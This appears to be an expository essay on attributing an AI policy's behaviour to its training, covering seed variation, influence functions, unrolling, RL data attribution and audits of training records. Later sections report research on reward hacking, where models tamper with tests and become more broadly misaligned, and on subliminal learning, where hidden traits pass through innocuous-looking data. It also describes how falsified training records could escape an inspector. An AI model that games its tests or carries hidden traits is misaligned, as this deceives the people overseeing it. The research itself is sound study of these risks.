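Two things can appear together by coincidence, so an experiment that changes when one of them appears is better evidence. Biderman and colleagues describe such an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024). Some language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before they improve at difficult grammar. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the representation led to the improvement by changing when it appeared.

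Other studies have found that language models first predict words by their overall frequency, then by the previous word, then by the previous two. A smooth curve for the average loss can hide sudden progress on particular skills.

Training history can also mislead. As models memorise a task, they may rely less on the induction heads that first let them do it. Someone who knew only how the heads formed would then overestimate their role in the finished model. An account based on training history therefore has to be checked against the final network, and vice versa.

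There is some evidence of this kind for policies too. McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero at successive points in its training and found that it learned piece values before subtler concepts such as king safety. The order of training also explains why Brown and Young's agents preferred features of the first object they had learned to reach. These two studies examined very different agents, so it's unclear whether policies in general go through regular stages.

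### One recipe, different networks

A training recipe without its random seed describes a whole set of networks. The can-collecting robot that ran flat on its first search is an example. After its rescue, it happens to search for cans until the battery is low again. Its estimates for waiting and recharging are both zero, so the program chooses between them at random. If it picks recharging, that estimate rises above zero and the robot always recharges after that. If it picks waiting, the robot will wait on a low battery for ever. The code, reward and environment are the same in both cases, yet one robot ends up with the best policy and the other stops searching altogether.

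Real networks vary as well. In the Gradient essay, Saphra describes text classifiers that her colleagues trained repeatedly with different seeds. The classifiers fell into distinct clusters, which handled unfamiliar text differently. Comparing only the finished networks could not have shown whether one cluster contained slower learners that would later join the other, so the researchers examined checkpoints saved during training. They found that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, while some others moved to the better cluster.

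This is a serious objection to using the recipe as a description of one network. If half the runs produce a robot that recharges, an operator can't predict from the recipe what the robot in the office will do. Adding the seed determines the outcome in principle, but the seed is an arbitrary number, and nobody can read the outcome from it.

The variation is also useful because it separates what the training recipe determines from what depends on chance. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that found the same high-level mechanisms in language models at different sizes and stages of training, although the units involved kept changing. The role of one unit is therefore not a general fact about such models. The main mechanisms of the Sokoban agent also reappeared when training began from different random starting points, so they probably follow from the recipe.

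Suppose a developer trains 20 networks from one recipe with different seeds, and all of them have a certain property. By the calculation used earlier for test episodes, the developer can be 95% confident that at least about 86% of runs from that recipe will have it (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Training 20 networks is affordable for a small game-playing agent but not for a large language model. Quanta Magazine quotes Saphra as saying that outside researchers can rarely study more than one run, or even the checkpoints of a single run.

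### Is training any easier to understand?

Lillicrap and Kording recommend the recipe because people understand it, but Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that this understanding doesn't extend to what happens when the recipe runs. The code, data and settings together give a complete and accurate representation of the training process, yet even experts who have them often can't anticipate its general course without running it. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and trace it to three properties of training.

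Training is sensitive to how the weights are initialised. In one experiment, a network learned its task with one initialisation method but not with another that differed in only one number. Stein and Raidl consider the method more important than the particular weights it produces, which is in tension with the evidence that the seed alone can matter.

Training also involves feedback, because each weight's update depends on all the other weights and changes the conditions for every later update. This makes it hard to work out the course of training mathematically, so researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them. Finally, training is sensitive to the data and its order. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image too slightly for people to see, and this reversed a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

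The logistic map, an equation from population biology that Stein and Raidl use as an illustration, shows that a short rule can produce results that are hard to predict. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.53, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996.

Stein and Raidl discuss only supervised learning. Reinforcement learning adds another source of feedback, because the policy's actions determine which data it learns from. The robot that ran flat once never collected the data that would have corrected its mistake. Training on reward may therefore be harder to predict than training on labels, even when its recipe is shorter.

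Biderman and colleagues answer this kind of pessimism by arguing that an approximate theory can still be useful. Thermodynamics works even though nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule. Similarly, the formula for a language model's loss leaves out nearly all the details of a run and still predicts the average loss. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for a coarser level of description, though they suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. So far, the successful predictions mostly concern averages, while someone responsible for a policy often needs to know about a rare action in a particular state.

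### A cause is not a description

The last objection applies even when people fully understand the training process. "The designers rewarded it for reaching the coin, which was always on the right" is a true account of how the CoinRun agent was trained, but it leaves out what the agent does when the coin is on the left. A faithful description has to include a claim about the policy itself, which someone would still have to derive from the training history.

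One reply is that training history can help predict what a slightly different agent would have done, which a list of this agent's actions can't reveal. Someone who knows how the agent learned can try to predict the effect of adding levels with the coin elsewhere, or of training for longer. Developers need such predictions when they build the next version, as does anyone who wants to prevent a fault from recurring. An operator deciding whether to trust the present version needs them less.

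Training history can also guide the search for a description. CoinRun's level generator puts the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. Anyone who read its code before training could have seen that the reward would not distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that heads to the right. They could not have told from the code which agent training would produce, so the researchers had to move the coin to find out.

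## Can a behaviour be traced to the training that caused it?

Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would have changed if its training data had been different. The most reliable method is to change the data and train again, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of the CoinRun training levels. Retraining for every question usually takes too much computation, so researchers have developed approximations. The best of these are now very accurate in some kinds of supervised learning, but much less accurate in reinforcement learning, where the policy collects its own data.

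### Influence functions

Suppose a training run takes four minutes and the training set contains 50,000 photographs. Leaving out each photograph in turn and retraining would take about 139 days. An influence function estimates all these effects from a single trained model, by calculating how the model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, give the classical formula as

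influence of example i = −∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w\*)

where

- w\* stands for the trained weights
- φ is the behaviour to explain, expressed as a number, such as the log-probability of an action, and ∇φ lists how much it changes with each weight
- ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and ∇ℓᵢ lists how much that loss changes with each weight
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the total loss curves around w\*.

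Raising an example's importance and removing it have opposite effects, so the estimated effect of removal is minus the influence.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts that a search of x hours finds wx cans. Its training data are two one-hour searches that found 2 and 3 cans, and a two-hour search that found 8. The total squared error is lowest at w = 3.5, so the model predicts 10.5 cans for a three-hour search. We want to know how much this prediction depends on each training example.

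The prediction is φ = 3w, so ∇φ = 3, and H = 2 × (1² + 1² + 2²) = 12. For the two-hour search, ∇ℓ = 2 × 2 × (7 − 8) = −4. Its influence is −3 × (1/12) × (−4) = 1, so removing it should lower the prediction by about 1. Here are the estimates for all three examples, with the results of retraining:

| Example removed | Estimated prediction | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, 2 cans | 11.25 | 11.4 |
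| 1 hour, 3 cans | 10.75 | 10.8 |
| 2 hours, 8 cans | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The estimates are close for the one-hour searches, but removing the two-hour search lowers the prediction by 3, although the formula estimates 1. The estimate is too low because the formula treats H as fixed, when this example supplies two thirds of it. A single example rarely matters so much in a set of thousands.

Lee and colleagues point out that the formula assumes training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, where H has an inverse. A neural network's loss is typically flat in many directions, so H has no inverse, and researchers have to add a correction to get an answer.

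### Unrolling the run

Unrolling doesn't assume that training has reached the lowest point. It follows the effect of an example through every step of training. In the model with one weight, let d be the rate at which w changes with the example's importance. Each step of gradient descent then updates both numbers:

w ← w − η × (gradient of the total loss)
d ← (1 − ηH)d − η∇ℓᵢ(w)

The first term in the second line carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second term adds the example's direct effect in the current step.

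Suppose training starts at w = 0, uses a step size of η = 0.05 and stops after two steps. The weight is then 2.94, and the model predicts 8.82 cans for a three-hour search. For the two-hour search, d is 1.6 after the first step and 1.4 after the second, so the unrolled estimate of the prediction without that search is 8.82 − 3 × 1.4 = 4.62. Retraining without it gives 2.70, while the influence formula, applied to the same unfinished model, gives 6.70. Unrolling is still an approximation because, like the influence formula, it treats the effect of removing an example as proportional to the effect of a tiny change, but it accounts for where training started and stopped.

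For a network, the calculation needs the weights and data from every training step. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does it exactly by working backwards from the last step to the first, reloading or recomputing earlier states as needed. Explaining one output this way takes about three to five times as long as training the model. Each further output requires another pass through the run, so explaining thousands of decisions takes a lot of computation.

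### One model or many

"What did this example do?" can mean two things. One is what would happen on average if someone reran the training recipe without it. The other is what this particular model owes to it. Suppose a developer trains four classifiers with different random seeds, then repeats each run without one photograph, and tests all eight classifiers on the same new image:

| Seed | Trained with the photograph | Trained without it |
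|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Right |
| 3 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

The photograph makes no difference on average, but the first classifier got the right answer because of it, and the third would have done better without it.

Ilyas and Engstrom address the question about one model by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so that in principle the data alone determine the model's behaviour. A method that answers the question perfectly for single models can also answer it for the training recipe, by averaging its results over many seeds. An answer about the recipe isn't enough to explain a single model, because an average over seeds doesn't show what happened in one run.

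Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions. They note that examples seen late in training have more influence, so reshuffling the data before retraining can change the answer. A developer choosing data for the next model needs the average, while an investigator asking why a policy in use made a particular mistake needs the answer for that policy.

### How well the estimates match retraining

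Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method by removing random parts of the training data, retraining each time and comparing the real losses with the estimated ones. They measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the retrained models in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the correlation was 0.96 when 1% of the data was removed, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. Another test used Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, with a small adapter trained on examples of instructions and answers. The correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. A rank correlation can be high even if the predicted sizes of the effects are wrong, as in the example with the cans, but here the predicted losses were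 also close to the real ones.

The correlation fell as more data was removed, up to 20%. The method also requires "smooth" training, in which slightly changing an example's importance has a predictable effect. Many standard training procedures must be modified to meet this condition. A simple fix is to treat the weights after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then can't trace anything to the data used in those steps.

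These results show that we can sometimes trace a trained network's output to its data almost exactly. But all the tests removed random examples, so the estimates may be worse for a group chosen for its large effect.

### Influence depends on the stage of learning

A single score for a training example's influence can hide opposite effects at different stages of training. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to list the features of plants and animals. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. While it was learning the first distinction, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows, since both are animals. The same example made it worse at listing the features of sparrows once it was learning to tell mammals from birds.

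The researchers checked this by retraining without "dog" and found the same pattern. They also removed examples for short periods only, and this had the largest effect when an example's estimated influence was at its peak.

They measured influence without using the inverse of H. A program samples many sets of weights close to the current ones and records how the losses on two examples vary. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, learning one example helps with the other. In Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, this measure showed that repeated patterns in text began to influence each other after about 128 training steps. The influence grew until about step 30,000 and then declined, which matches earlier findings about induction heads in these models.

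In a separate small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight sped up the formation of induction heads more when done just as the heads began to form than when done earlier.

Lee and colleagues warn that when a method adds up a training example's effects over the whole run, opposite effects can cancel out. If "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow" by 3 units early on and raises it by 3 later, its total influence is zero. That total may correctly predict the result of removing "dog" from the whole run, but "dog" still affected how the network learned about sparrows.

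### When the policy collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, removing one episode can change all the later ones. The can-collecting robot ran out of power on its first low-battery search and never tried another. Deleting that search from the log won't show what the robot would have learned without it, because all the later entries come from a robot that avoids such searches. Without that experience, it might have searched on a low battery later, found some cans and kept doing so.

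The difference between one model and the average of many is also sharper in reinforcement learning. A classifier's developer can repeat the training without a certain photograph, because the photograph exists independently of the run. If the robot starts again with a new seed, the unlucky trial may never happen, and then there is nothing to remove. So we can really only ask how a single episode affected the run in which it occurred.

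Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, avoid the problem by studying offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. Their method has four steps:

1. A sequence model converts each recording, or a short stretch of it, into a list of numbers.
2. A program groups similar lists into clusters. Some clusters have a recognisable theme, such as falling into lava in a grid world or refilling oxygen in Seaquest.
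3. The researchers train a new policy without each cluster in turn, keeping all the other settings the same.
4. To explain a decision, they find the cluster whose removal changes the action most. If several tie, they choose the one whose removal changes the data least.

The 60 recordings from a grid world formed 10 clusters, the 717 from Seaquest formed 8, and the 1,000 from the half-cheetah formed 10, so only 28 extra policies had to be trained, one for each cluster. This makes the answers coarse, because a Seaquest decision can be traced only to one of eight clusters. The procedure also always selects a cluster, even if the action stays the same whichever one is removed. If the action does change, the policy might only be sensitive to any loss of data. Removing random groups of recordings of the same size would test this.

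Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce Deshmukh and colleagues' results and found that three of the main claims partly held. They could not support the remaining claim, which came from a small study of people. Participants in that study reportedly misidentified what influenced an agent's decision 30% of the time on average. The method is promising for policies trained on fixed recordings, but most well-known policies learned by acting in their environment.

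### Attribution within one round

In each round of training, the reinforcement learning method PPO collects records of the policy's play, then uses them to update the policy's weights. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes attribution manageable by looking at one round at a time, since the round's data are fixed once play is over.

One method compares the direction in which a training record pushes the weights with the direction that makes a chosen action more likely. If a record pushes two weights by (2, −1), and the action becomes more likely in the direction (1, 3), the score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1, so the record made the action slightly less likely. The same method can measure whether a record increased the policy's return.

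In a motorway simulation, Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down when close behind another car. At first, the most influential training records were those where slowing down had seemed better than expected, or another action worse, regardless of the traffic. Later, they were mostly records of similar situations, with a car close ahead. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and showed no clear pattern. The trace shows when the agent began to connect slowing down with being close behind another car, which the final policy alone could not show.

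The most harmful records often had wrong advantage estimates. In the frozen lake task, for example, some poor actions had high positive estimates. Removing harmful records and repeating the update generally improved the policy's return. Filtering records in every round let policies match standard training's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, depending on the task.

This is good evidence that the scores identify records that matter within a round. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because the scores do not account for how a record changes the data the policy collects later.

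### Attribution across rounds

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to include those later effects. They define an example's influence as the change in the final policy from removing the example from a single update and replaying the rest of training, including the collection of new data. To estimate this without retraining, they unroll the training run and extend the formula for how an effect spreads. The existing term covers the effect on later updates, and they add a second term for the effect on which data the policy collects.

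They tested the estimates on two simulated robots by removing groups of records and retraining for two rounds, with new data collected by the changed policy. These are the rank correlations between the estimated and the real effects:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Comparing directions, without unrolling | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Unrolling, ignoring changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |
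| Unrolling, including changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Unrolling helped, but even the best correlations are far below the 0.96 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported for a classifier. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and newly collected episodes contain random events that no method could predict. Still, a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak for us to identify with confidence which experience caused a particular action.

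Including the changes in later data made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this part of the effect stays small relative to the rest. They caution that it may not always be small, and the test covered only two rounds. It can be large, as in the example of the can-collecting robot.

In the lunar lander, Liu and colleagues found that some records that seemed harmful within one round were beneficial over several. When records were removed according to the estimates over several rounds, the policies needed 42.8% less experience on average to match standard training. An estimate can be accurate enough to improve training, where errors about individual records average out, but too inaccurate to explain a single decision.

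### Experiments on the training itself

Researchers can also change one part of training and compare the resulting models. This can show that a certain type of training caused a behaviour, but not which single example did.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as tampering with tests. They reported that language models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's own training environments also became misaligned more broadly. If this is right, a description limited to the trained tasks, such as "it cheats on programming tests", would leave out the most important consequence of the training.

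Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the same effect outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They reported that misalignment spread only to some extent. A reader pointed out in a comment on their post that misalignment rates were low on all but one of the evaluations and that the margins of error were fairly wide.

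The comment also raises a possible conflict with Anthropic's results on inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions ask for or permit cheating. This is meant to make the model less likely to generalise from cheating to other misbehaviour. In the institute's experiments, however, the prompt that asked the model to hack led to the highest average misalignment rate, though the margins of error are so wide that this may be chance. The evidence suggests that learning to cheat can cause wider misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet predict when it will.

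### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case, which they called subliminal learning, where reading the training data would not reveal the cause of a behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is told to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. A student model, which is never given the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is sometimes much more likely to say "cat".

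Someone who inspected the lists would find only numbers, but the explanation is obvious once we know that the teacher model that wrote them had a preference for cats. The numbers carry a signal that is hard to detect without access to the teacher. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who traced the effect to places in the lists where the teacher and student would have produced different digits. When training skipped those digits, the effect disappeared.

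Nief and colleagues show that the data's origin is only part of the cause. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 lists from each teacher. The effect depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how the weights can change. For wolves, the share of answers that mentioned the animal was 8.9% before training. After training, it was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared.

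It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, the percentages for wolves were:

| Prompt during training | Tested with "You are Qwen…" | Tested with no prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

A tester who tried only the wrong prompt could therefore conclude that the student had no unusual preference for wolves. The strength of the effect also depended more on the seed used to generate the lists than on the seed used to train the student, so knowing which model generated the data isn't enough to predict it.

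It is unclear whether these findings apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through the company's online service. Users of the service can't see how it changes the weights, so Nief and colleagues studied open models.

### Missing and false records

All these methods need records of training. An influence function needs the training examples, and unrolling also needs their order and the model's states during training. If a policy learned by acting, the methods also need its episodes, which a developer may discard after each round. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish any of these records, so in most cases only they could try to trace a behaviour to its cause.

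Outsiders can sometimes test whether a model trained on a particular text. If the model predicts the text much better than similar texts written after its training ended, the text may have been in its training data. But the text may just be easy to predict, or the training data may have contained only a quotation or a near copy. A text that appeared once among billions in the training data may also leave no measurable trace.

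A cooperative developer could let an inspector replay part of the run. The inspector starts from one saved checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and checks that the result matches the next checkpoint. Replaying everything takes as much computation as the original training, so the inspector would have to sample. If 5 of 1,000 stretches between checkpoints are false and the inspector replays 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is only about 23%. Because computers round differently, the inspector also has to accept small mismatches, which could conceal small changes to the data.

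Even an exact match can't always prove which data a model trained on. In the example with the cans, suppose the developer's records list one-hour searches that found 1 and 4 cans instead of 2 and 3. Both pairs add up to 5, so they give the same total gradient at every value of w, and every checkpoint would match the false record exactly. In a large network, a false record is much less likely to match exactly by accident, but the inspector has to consider a developer who makes it match deliberately.

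A training record can also be accurate and still omit the cause of a behaviour. An inspector who replayed the wolf-loving student's training would confirm that it had trained on those lists of numbers, but could not check who wrote them, because the replay would give the same result whichever author the record listed.
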